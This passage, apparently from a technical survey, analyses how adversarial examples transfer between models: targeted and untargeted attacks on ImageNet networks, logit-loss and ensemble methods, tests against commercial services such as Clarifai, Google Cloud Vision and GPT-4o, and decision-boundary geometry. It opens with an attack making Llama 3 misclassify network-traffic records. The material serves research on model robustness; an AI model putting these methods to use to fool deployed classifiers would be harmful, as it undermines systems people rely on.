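A comparison with random changes largely supports that reading. On RT-IoT2022, with a budget of 0.15, the attack fooled Llama 3 on 60.7% of records, and random changes to the same measurements fooled it on 45.2%. On HIKARI-2021 the rates were 12.6% and 8.9%. The attack did better than random changes in all six runs, so some of the effect came from the source model, but random changes achieved more than 70% of the attack's success rate on both datasets. When Li gave Llama 3 the same information in JSON format, random changes did slightly better than the attack on RT-IoT2022 and clearly better on HIKARI-2021.

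The traffic data also can't be checked by eye, as images of digits can. Li did not require the altered measurements to be consistent with one another or the altered traffic to still work as an attack. Some records may therefore describe traffic that could not exist or is no longer malicious, and if the victim model changes its answer on one of these, the new answer is not clearly an error.

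## Targeted and untargeted attacks on five ImageNet networks

In Li's experiment on network traffic, random changes accounted for much of the attack's success because a fragile victim model misclassifies almost any altered input. A targeted attack is a stricter test, since corrupting the input alone rarely produces one particular wrong answer. If the victim's errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would match the attacker's target 11% of the time on MNIST but only 0.1% on ImageNet.

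Liu and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks on ImageNet in 2016. They downloaded five networks already trained on it: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. For each of 100 images that every network classified correctly, they chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true one. For example, the target class for an image of a viaduct was "window screen".

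### One source network

The main attack adjusted an image for 100 steps with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. The untargeted version minimised −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the source gives the true class. The targeted version minimised −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of the chosen class. Neither version had a fixed budget for the size of the change, or distortion, which Liu and colleagues controlled through the step size. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they reported distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, here on a scale of 0 to 255, and it averaged about 23. A max-norm budget of 16/255 keeps this figure at 16 or below, so these perturbations were larger than those in most later work on ImageNet.

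Under the untargeted attack, every source network misclassified all of its own adversarial examples, and the other networks classified between 5% and 39% of them correctly. Gaussian noise of about the same size also lowered the other networks' accuracy, to between 67% and 86%.

Every targeted example produced the chosen class on its source network, but only 0% to 4% did so on another network, depending on the pair. Raising the distortion to about 31 changed this range only to 0% to 5%. Even when Liu and colleagues counted any example that put the chosen class among the other network's top five predictions, the highest rate at the original distortion was 11%.

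These rates are still above chance. Across the 20 pairs of source and victim, the victims returned the chosen class in 31 of 2,000 tests, compared with about 2 expected if errors were spread evenly across classes. Noise never produced the chosen class. A little of the targeted effect therefore transferred, but far too little to be useful to an attacker.

With smaller steps, a distortion of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled the source on every image, but the other networks kept 84% to 100% accuracy. As with the digit networks, perturbations that barely crossed the source's boundary rarely crossed another network's. A single large step along the gradient transferred about as well as 100 steps of optimisation at the same distortion. The other networks averaged 18% accuracy after the single step and 20% after the optimisation.

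Different networks often made the same mistake. When untargeted examples made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong class in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. Similarity between classes probably explains some of this agreement, as it may have with digits, since ImageNet has many breeds of dog. The targeted attacks used hand-picked targets that excluded such easy confusions, and they rarely made another network give the chosen class.

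### Four source networks at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They attacked four of the five at once and kept the fifth as the victim. The ensemble attack looks for the image x* that minimises

−log(Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(x*)) + λ·d(x*, x)

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the chosen class, d is the distortion and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. In the experiments each weight was ¼ and λ was 0, so the attack simply raised the average probability of the chosen class.

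The average probability can be high even if one network is not fooled. If three networks give the chosen class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.745 and the loss is only 0.29. This is why the targeted examples did not always work even on the four networks used to make them, where success ranged from 63% to 99%.

| Network left out | Chosen class returned (distortion about 30) | Accuracy under untargeted attack (distortion about 17) |
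|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 2% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 1% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 5% |

Shared architecture explains part of the jump in targeted success. Whenever a ResNet was the victim, the other two ResNets were among the sources. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no network from the same family in the ensemble, and they assigned the target class much less often. The larger distortion cannot explain the jump, because single-source examples at about the same distortion had a targeted success rate of at most 5%.

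Using an ensemble of four source models also improved untargeted attacks, reducing the attacked models' accuracy to at most 6% with a smaller distortion than before. Targeted attacks using the ensemble still failed more often than they succeeded.

### The test on Clarifai

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and model type they did not know. Clarifai gave 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 labels unrelated to the true class, and gave 2% labels close to the target class. For examples made on an ensemble of all the networks except ResNet-152, the figures were 76% and 18%. The ensemble examples had more distortion, about 31 compared with 24, which may account for some of the difference between 57% and 76%.

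The scoring was subjective because Clarifai returned descriptive tags instead of ImageNet classes, so Liu and colleagues had to judge whether the tags came close to the target. Some cases are convincing, such as the tags "sea seal" and "ocean" for a pug with the target "sea lion", and "window" and "wall" for the viaduct. Others are debatable. For a water buffalo with the target "rugby ball", Clarifai returned "pastime", followed by "print", "illustration" and "art", and it returned similar words about pictures for several unrelated targets. A stricter judge might have counted fewer than 18, but the difference from VGG-16's 2 is large enough to remain even if some of the judgments were changed.

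### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

An untargeted example can leave the region of inputs that the victim assigns to the true class in any direction, but a targeted example has to land in the region for one chosen class. Suppose a perturbation lowers the victim's score for the true class from 10 to 6, raises its score for the chosen class from 1 to 5, and raises its score for a third class from 4 to 7. The victim now returns the third class, so the untargeted attack succeeds and the targeted one fails, even though the chosen class's score rose the most.

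Few classes may be reachable in any one direction. Liu and colleagues varied a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's input gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. In the resulting plane, each network predicted between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 classes. A one-step attack moves along a single line, and most one-step targeted examples did fail even on their source network. However, the count comes from one plane through one image, and an iterative attack can leave that plane.

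On the network under attack, reaching a chosen class takes only modestly more distortion than reaching the nearest wrong one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured the smallest perturbations that achieved each goal on the same images at several resolutions, and found that the difference shrank as the resolution rose. This agrees with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that each class's region extends in almost every direction. The hard part, then, is finding a perturbation that reaches the chosen class on two networks at once.

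Transfer rates also depend on which class the attacker targets. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) varied the target by its rank in the original image's prediction list. An attack with the usual cross-entropy loss transferred 89.9% of the time when the target was the runner-up, and 25.1% when it ranked last of the 1,000 classes. With the runner-up as the target, the attacker is trying to cause the mistake that the victim was most likely to make anyway. Two studies that choose their targets differently can therefore report very different rates for the same attack.

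### More iterations and a different loss

Targeted attacks from a single source network stayed weak for several years. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, describes a test in which a leading team's ten-step targeted attacks lowered other networks' accuracy but produced the chosen class in close to 0% of cases.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, blamed the loss function. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, zⱼ for each class j, and then turns the logits into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Σₖ exp(zₖ). For a chosen class t, the cross-entropy loss is

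L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and its derivative with respect to the chosen class's logit is

∂L/∂zₜ = −1 + pₜ

As the attack succeeds on the source model, pₜ approaches 1 and the derivative approaches 0. The derivative is −0.5 when pₜ is 0.5, but only −0.01 when pₜ is 0.99. Many attacks also use momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one. Li, Deng and colleagues found that successive perturbations became nearly identical, as the attack kept moving in an old direction instead of toward the target.

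One targeted attack replaces cross-entropy with a distance whose gradient grows near the target, and adds a term that pushes the image away from its true class. With five source networks, 20 iterations and a budget of 16/255, these changes raised average targeted success on the held-out network from 29.1% to 38.0%.

Zhao and colleagues proposed something simpler, which was to drop the probabilities and maximise the chosen class's logit:

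L = −zₜ, so ∂L/∂zₜ = −1

The derivative stays the same however confident the source model becomes. They also ran the attack for 300 iterations, whereas most earlier studies had stopped at 20 or fewer. The table shows some of their single-source results, on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Source and victim | Cross-entropy, 20 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit loss, 20 | Logit loss, 300 |
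|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The logit loss averaged 22.7% over all twelve pairs after 300 iterations, and cross-entropy averaged 9.9%. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) ran the logit attack five times with Zhao and colleagues' code and obtained similar rates, such as 71.8% compared with their 72.5%. Rates varied widely between pairs. Attacks transferred well from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 but poorly in the other direction, and almost none transferred to Inception-v3.

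The extra iterations also reversed the ranking of Li, Deng and colleagues' loss and cross-entropy. In an ensemble test where the victim resembled some of the sources, their loss led by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 iterations, but cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4% after 100. The earlier advantage came partly from stopping both attacks too soon.

More iterations alone were not enough. In 2016, Liu and colleagues used 100, enough for their loss to converge, and saw almost no targeted transfer from single source networks. Zhao and colleagues' attacks also resized and padded the image at random before each gradient calculation. A perturbation that has to work on many shifted and rescaled copies can't depend on the exact alignment of pixels in the source network. When they tested their three transfer techniques separately, only resizing and padding produced substantial targeted success, while momentum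 and a fixed smoothing of the gradient made little difference.

The vanishing derivative is also an incomplete explanation of why the logit loss works. By the chain rule, the input gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = −(1 − pₜ)(∇ₓzₜ − Σⱼ qⱼ∇ₓzⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other classes and qⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − pₜ) is each one's share of the remaining probability. The shrinking factor 1 − pₜ affects only the gradient's length. The attack takes the sign of each entry, which discards length, and the momentum method divides each gradient by its total size before adding it. Until the gradient is so small that rounding errors swamp it, the attack should move just as far as before.

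The two losses also differ in direction. Cross-entropy raises the chosen class's score relative to the classes that still score close to it on the source network, and those classes may be different on another network. The logit loss raises the chosen class's score regardless of the others. This difference could explain some of the logit loss's advantage, but Zhao and colleagues did not separate the effect of direction from that of size.

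They finished by testing Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with examples made on all four of their networks. The service returned the chosen class for 18% of 100 images and dropped the true class for 51%. With cross-entropy, the untargeted rate was also 51%, but the targeted rate was only 7%. The 18% is a generous count because the target only had to appear somewhere in a list of up to ten labels.

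### Generators trained for one class

Another approach trains a second network, called a generator, to turn any image into an adversarial example for one chosen class. This requires extra images and a separate generator for each target class, but once trained, a generator produces examples quickly. Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with one such method, TTP, which trains the generator to make the source network respond to altered images as it does to real images of the target class.

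With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, TTP reached 79.6% on DenseNet-121 and 78.6% on VGG-16, slightly more than the logit attack's 75.9% and 72.5%. At 8/255, the logit attack did better on DenseNet-121, with 44.5% to TTP's 37.5%, and the two were level on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues suggested that TTP relies on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which needs a larger budget. With four ResNets as sources at 8/255, the logit attack was far ahead, with 92.6% to TTP's 63.2% on DenseNet-121.

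*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black Box Targeted Attacks* (2023) introduces M3D, a later generator trained against two networks at once. Training penalises perturbations on which the networks disagree, to keep the generator from overfitting to one of them.

### More source networks

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tried 4, 10 and 20 source networks and found that targeted success rose with each increase. With 20 equally weighted sources, the attack made VGG-19 predict the chosen class 54% of the time on the first attempt. When the attack used VGG-19's answers to adjust the weights, success reached 96% within 50 queries. The 96% result doesn't measure transfer, because it relied on those answers, but it shows that the same 20 networks could produce a working perturbation for almost every image with the right weights.

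Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the one behind the 2016 experiments, went up to 64 sources. They attacked 100 images with a budget of 8/255 and five target classes: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. For T sources, targeted success roughly followed

success = α log T + C

where α and C depend on the victim and the target. Under this formula every doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 sources to 64 gains no more than going from one to two. The fit was approximate, with a typical error of five or six points, and the formula must fail eventually because success cannot exceed 100%.

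The pattern appeared only with methods that reduce conflict between the source models' gradients. These gradients are nearly orthogonal, as the 2016 experiments also found, so they largely cancel in a plain average of many. Attack success still rose with more sources under plain averaging, but more slowly.

Untargeted attacks were so much easier than targeted ones that Liu, Chen and colleagues had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see any trend, because success quickly reached 100% at larger budgets. Targeted success was still rising at 8/255.

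A further experiment used twelve CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, as sources and commercial systems that describe images as victims. At 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the target object 99% of the time for cats, 91% for ships and 52% for cars. At 8/255 the figures were 58%, 57% and 22%. Perturbations look more like the target as the number of sources grows, and *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* likens the task at 16/255 and above to generating an image. If a faint cat is visible in the altered picture, a description that mentions a cat is not entirely wrong, so the higher figures may overstate how often the systems made a true error.

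### The gap in 2026

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gives the most recent comparison. It runs targeted attacks for 300 iterations and untargeted attacks for 10, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and usually with ResNet-50 as the source model. The attacked models include three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. DRA, which retrains the source model before using it, is one of the strongest untargeted attacks in the table. L2T transforms the image before each gradient calculation.

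| Victim | Untargeted, DRA | Targeted, L2T | Targeted, M3D | Targeted, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 96.8% | 80.5% | 89.2% | 22.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% | 88.6% | 79.8% | 16.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 95.0% | 79.4% | 59.0% | 19.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 75.3% | 41.5% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PiT (transformer) | 77.7% | 75.3% | 35.8% | 5.5% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 88.7% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 24.7% |
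| Swin (transformer) | 86.4% | 84.3% | 60.5% | 10.5% |
| Adversarially trained network | 70.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The best targeted attack now transfers from one convolutional network to others 83% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the best untargeted attack. In 2016, the rates were about 2% and 80%, even with larger perturbations. Most of this gap has closed for the best attack, although researchers designed it for untargeted use.

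L2T also does well across architecture families, averaging 74% on the four transformers, compared with 82% for DRA. The exception is ViT, where it trails DRA by 34 points. On Visformer, which combines convolutions with the transformer design, L2T beats DRA. Since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, DRA cannot have been the strongest possible untargeted attack on Visformer.

The success rates of other targeted attacks fell much more between the convolutional networks and the transformers. M3D's average dropped from 76% to 51%, and the logit loss's from 20% to 11%. A plain ensemble attack of the kind introduced in 2016 reached at most 0.9% on any transformer. The logit loss also did much worse than in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where it transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 62.7% of the time. This may be because the benchmark by default combines each loss with momentum alone and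 leaves out random resizing.

Against the adversarially trained network, targeted attacks still fail almost completely. The untargeted attack's 70.8% exaggerates the contrast because it includes the network's ordinary errors. Even plain I-FGSM scores 39.7% on this network. These errors are rarely in the chosen class, so they add almost nothing to the targeted figures. Success also depends on the perturbation budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that at 4/255, most targeted attacks succeed almost 0% of the time, even on networks without adversarial training.

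## Shared adversarial directions and nearby decision boundaries

The more directions around an image that fool each of two models, the more likely it is that some fool both. Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions in 2017 and then measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries.

### Counting independent directions

They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none repeats part of another. Let g be the source model's input gradient at an image with d pixel values. To a linear approximation, a small perturbation raises the loss by its dot product with g. A unit vector whose cosine with g is α therefore raises the loss α times as fast as the gradient direction does. The lemma gives the largest number of orthogonal unit vectors that can each have a cosine of at least α with g:

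k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The upper limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If r₁ to rₖ are orthogonal unit vectors, the squared components of g along them cannot add up to more than the squared length of g:

‖g‖² ≥ (g·r₁)² + … + (g·rₖ)² ≥ kα²‖g‖²

Dividing by α²‖g‖² gives k ≤ 1/α², and a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions.

We can reach the limit with k perpendicular axes. The diagonal that makes the same angle with all of them has a cosine of 1/√k with each axis, just as the diagonal of a cube has a cosine of 1/√3 with each edge it meets. Since k is at most 1/α², this cosine is at least α. Rotating the axes together until the diagonal points along g gives the vectors we need.

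For α = 0.2, 1/α² is 25, so an image can have 25 orthogonal directions, each about 78° from the gradient.

The value of α depends on the attack. Suppose the loss must rise by γ before the model makes a mistake, and the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of ε. Each direction r must then satisfy ε(r·g) ≥ γ, which gives

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

If a step along the gradient must have length 1 to cause a mistake, a budget of 5 gives α = 0.2 and 25 directions, and a budget of 10 gives 100 directions. The paper prints this fraction upside down. It also states that the number of directions grows with γ and shrinks with ε, when it actually shrinks with γ and grows with ε. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) later gave a version of the relation that agrees with the fraction above.

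### How many directions two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to two pairs of MNIST networks, using perturbations of length 5. The networks in one pair were fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and those in the other pair were convolutional. The researchers also drew random points from the space spanned by each image's directions.

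| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fooled the source, average per image | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fooled the victim | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points that fooled the victim | 89% | 63% |

The estimate of about 25 dimensions comes from the fully connected pair, where 56% of the source model's directions also fooled the victim model. For the convolutional pair, only 15% did, or about two directions per image.

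Random points fooled the convolutional victim 63% of the time, although few of the separate directions did. The linear approximation may explain why. Mixing the directions with positive weights gives a vector much closer to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.8, compared with 0.26 for each of 15 separate directions. If the random points were mixtures of this kind, the test was close to an ordinary gradient attack, which transferred 69% of the time between the same two networks. If the weights had random signs instead, the mixtures would point against the gradient half the time and lower the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* accordingly describes the adversarial region as a cone, not a subspace.

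The MNIST counts are also flawed because Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1 before testing each image, which changes a perturbation's direction. Clipping happens often on MNIST because most pixels are already close to pure black or white. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) checked 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of perturbations was still exactly orthogonal after clipping. They concluded that the dimension counts rest on ill-defined subspaces. Vectors that are not orthogonal can still be linearly independent, so the true number of dimensions may be close to the reported counts, but the lemma no longer applies to them.

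Paiton and colleagues searched for adversarial directions that were orthogonal and kept every pixel within its valid range. On CIFAR-10 they found 50 for each of 100 images, the limit they had set for the search, and the distance to the decision boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. On MNIST they found fewer than 30 for over 95% of the images. These results support the idea of large adversarial regions, but each comes from a single network, so they don't show how much of a region two networks share.

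An experiment on malware avoids the clipping problem. Tramèr and colleagues described each Android app in the DREBIN collection by 1,000 yes-or-no features. They divided the most influential features into groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. Because no two groups shared a feature, the perturbations were orthogonal. On average, 42 groups fooled the source model and 22 of those also fooled the victim, while flipping ten random features caused no extra errors. Tramèr and colleagues did not check that every altered app still matched its label as malware or harmless.

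An attack has to choose such directions separately for each image. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead confined attacks on ImageNet-sized inputs to one fixed subspace. Success dropped significantly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input's dimensions, or about 15,000, so 25 directions fixed in advance would be of little use to an attacker.

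### Distances to and between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues next compared the boundaries themselves. Starting from an image x, they moved in a direction u until the model changed its answer. The minimum distance is

D(f, x, u) = the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + tu) ≠ f(x)

and the inter-boundary distance between two models is the difference between their minimum distances along the same line:

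|D(f₁, x, u) − D(f₂, x, u)|

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" uses three kinds of direction from an input. The legitimate direction leads to the nearest test image of another class. The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example made on the source model. The random direction leads to a randomly drawn input that the source model puts in a different class.

The models were logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, all trained on MNIST. Boundaries were closest in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones. In all three kinds of direction, the boundaries of most pairs of models were closer to each other than the image was to the source model's boundary. For example, in the legitimate direction, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary.

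Because the boundaries are close together, a perturbation that overshoots one tends to cross the other. Between two neural networks, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the boundaries averaged 0.32. The victim's boundary was therefore at most 1.96 away on average, and the attack used perturbations of length 5. A perturbation of length 1.65 would often fall short, as Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations did.

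The argument doesn't depend on the large budget, because 1.96 is well below 2.83, the smallest distance in Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits.

The SVM was an exception. When it was the source, the gaps between decision boundaries in adversarial directions were much larger, which fits the weak transfer from SVMs to neural networks in other experiments. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this was because their SVM handled the ten classes by training a separate classifier for each digit against all the others.

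They repeated the measurement with an adversarially trained victim, and the average gap rose from 0.32 to 0.63. An attack then needed a perturbation of length about 2.27 (1.64 plus 0.63), still far less than 5. They concluded that adversarial training had hardly moved the boundary and had mainly made the victim's own gradient less useful to an attacker.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found the same problem on ImageNet, in an Inception v3 network trained on one-step adversarial examples. The network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of one-step examples made with its own gradient, and 36.3% of those made with Inception v4's. The training had made the loss surface curve sharply near each image, so the network's gradient there no longer pointed towards the nearest mistakes and was less useful for finding them than another network's gradient.

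Other adversarially trained networks have more distant boundaries, so the small displacement on MNIST is not a general property of adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a boundary within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of all 100 images, while an adversarially trained network of the same design still had 65.4% accuracy at that distance.

### Boundary plots on ImageNet

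Liu and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries of their five networks around the anemone fish photograph, in the plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Each network classified the fish correctly only in a central region, and the five regions had closely matching outlines, even though the average cosine between two networks' gradients was at most 0.04. All five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so moving along the gradient soon fooled every network.

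The plot also suggests why different networks make some of the same mistakes. Just outside the central region, along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets classified the fish as an orange, but farther away their predictions differed.

VGG-16's central region contained a small hole in which it misclassified the image, although it classified the surrounding points correctly. None of the other networks had a hole there. A perturbation ending in the hole would fool VGG-16 alone, while a larger one that left the central region would fool all five. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues' smallest perturbations rarely transferred.

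A larger perturbation is not always better, however. When Liu and colleagues increased the distortion of another image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction switched between wrong and right several times before it stayed wrong. The minimum distance is only the distance to the first switch, so a perturbation that goes beyond it may land back in the correct region.

They also plotted the region that each network assigned to the target class of a targeted attack, using an example made on every network except ResNet-101. The regions of the four source networks matched well. ResNet-101's region was in roughly the same place but much smaller, so a targeted example was less likely to fall inside it.

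Two models' decision boundaries may match in one plane but be far apart in another. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on a single image. They averaged ResNet-34's gradient over many noisy copies of the image, then split the gradient at the original image into a part along this average and a part perpendicular to it. A small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's prediction. A small step along the averaged gradient also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step in the perpendicular direction did not.

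*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) reports that a network trained to imitate several others matched their decision boundaries close to the image but had not learned the wide, irregular regions farther out. One-step attacks from this network transferred well, and iterative attacks transferred less well. The paper attributes this to the network matching the others only near the image.

### A perturbation made from class averages

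If models trained on the same task have similar boundaries, the data may be the reason. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that needs no source model. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they took half the difference between the average images of the classes:

δ = ½(average of class +1 − average of class −1)

They then moved every image a distance ε towards the other class's average:

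x* = x − ε · y · δ/‖δ‖

An accurate linear classifier should be vulnerable to shifting an input towards the other class's average. Its score is w·x + b, and if w has a positive cosine with δ, each step of this shift moves the score towards the wrong class. The weights of Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for 3s and 7s pointed roughly along δ.

A neural network also ends in a linear classifier, but one that acts on features φ(x), the output of all the earlier layers. For the attack to work, moving an image between the averages in pixel space must also move its features between their class averages. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the average features. The features then change by

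φ(x*) − φ(x) = p·δ_φ + q·s

where s is a sideways direction, perpendicular to δ_φ and of the same length. Let Δ be the cosine between the final layer's weights and δ_φ. Tramèr and colleagues' sufficient condition is that Δ is much larger than the classifier's error rate and that, on average over the data,

−y·p ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ)·|q|

The 1 represents a move of half the distance between the averages, which is roughly enough to reach the boundary. The last term accounts for sideways movement that pushes the score back towards the correct class. If the condition holds, the theorem guarantees a nonzero probability that the perturbation fools the classifier.

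However, the last term is too small. The proof uses 1 − Δ as the upper bound on the cosine between the weights and the sideways direction, but the cosine can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). With Δ = 0.6, the maximum is 0.8 instead of 0.4. Replacing 1 − Δ with √(1 − Δ²) corrects the condition and makes it harder to meet.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the perturbation on MNIST's 3s and 7s with ε = 4:

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Meets the printed condition |
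|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The quadratic classifier can use products of pairs of pixels as well as the pixels themselves. Guessing would give about 50%, so the shift left three of the four classifiers at or below chance. The digits were still easy to read, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. The convolutional network misclassified 24% of the shifted images even though it did not meet the condition.

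The shift also worked on DREBIN, where changing fewer than ten features on average lowered a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. Some transfer can therefore occur between models that are alike only in having learned the difference between the same class averages. The convolutional network's greater resistance suggests that this explains only part of transferability.

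### The XOR counterexample

Despite these results, adversarial examples do not always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues stated the hypothesis that if two models are accurate on a task and both are vulnerable to adversarial examples, examples made on one will fool the other, and then built a dataset on which this hypothesis fails.

They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier for 3s and 7s, both more than 98% accurate. Adversarial examples of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Next they altered two pixels, u and v, at the centre of every image and allowed pixel values to be negative. In a 3 the two pixels had opposite signs, and in a 7 they had the same sign. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern from logic:

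| Digit | Possible signs of u and v | Sign of u × v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (+, −) or (−, +) | Negative |
| 7 | (+, +) or (−, −) | Positive |

A linear classifier cannot use this pattern. If the two sign combinations for each digit are equally common, each pixel is positive half the time in both classes, so no weighted sum of u and v separates the classes. The linear classifier still has to rely on the shape of the digit. The quadratic classifier can use the product u × v, which identifies the digit perfectly.

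After retraining, ordinary gradient-based examples fooled only the linear classifier, and reversing the sign of one of the two centre pixels fooled only the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping the sign of both pixels, but that would leave their product unchanged.) An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

The counterexample shows that accuracy and vulnerability do not guarantee transfer, even when both models receive exactly the same inputs. Both classifiers had decision boundaries close to the images, but in different directions. The counterexample does not show how often this happens with natural data, because Tramèr and colleagues added an artificial feature that predicted the class perfectly but that only one of the models could use. Later work would call this a non-robust feature, because it predicts the class but a small perturbation can reverse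 it.

### Explanation or restatement

Wu and colleagues objected that similar decision boundaries cannot explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. In their ImageNet tests, 58.7% of the adversarial examples that an iterative attack generated on DenseNet-121 also fooled VGG-13, but only 15.9% of those generated on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121.

The inter-boundary distance largely avoids this objection, because Tramèr and colleagues measured it along the source model's adversarial direction. When the models swap roles, the direction changes, so the distance can change too. For example, a small perturbation along DenseNet-121's adversarial directions may cross VGG-13's boundary, while a much larger one may be needed to cross DenseNet-121's boundary along VGG-13's directions.

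Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, defended the role of boundaries by considering one example at a time. An adversarial example transfers exactly when the original image and the altered one lie on different sides of a boundary in the victim model. This is true by definition, because a boundary is where the model's answer changes. For a single example, citing the position of the victim's boundary therefore only restates that the example transferred, without explaining why.

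The two models' boundaries were usually close in legitimate and random directions, which the definition does not require. The measured distances also correctly predict that perturbations that barely cross the source model's boundary will transfer poorly. They do not explain why separately trained models have boundaries in similar places, though the class averages give part of the answer for simple models.

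Katzir and Elovici's experiments show how much decision boundaries can differ even between models with the same architecture and training data. They trained 101 convolutional networks on MNIST, changing only the random starting weights. Using one network as the source, they made 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 images with an attack that stays very close to the source's boundary. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the other networks. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the figure was 36%.

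The same MNIST examples fooled random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 74% of the time. A convolutional network's boundary is unlikely to resemble a forest's more than it resembles another convolutional network's. More probably, forests are easy to fool, as the single decision tree seemed to be in Papernot and colleagues' comparison, so their high rate is not evidence of similar boundaries.

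## Gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variability

The high error rate of Katzir and Elovici's random forests suggests that some victim models are easy to fool whichever source model is used. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) separated the victim's sensitivity from how well the source model's perturbation suits that victim.

### The first-order prediction

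Let ĝ be the source model's input gradient at an image and g the victim's. An attacker with a budget of Euclidean length ε moves straight along the source's gradient, so the perturbation is δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. If the victim's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

δ·g = ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the source's gradient cancels out. In a direct attack on the victim the cosine is 1, so the loss rises by ε‖g‖, the most that any perturbation of this length can achieve. The cosine is therefore the share of a direct attack's effect that survives transfer.

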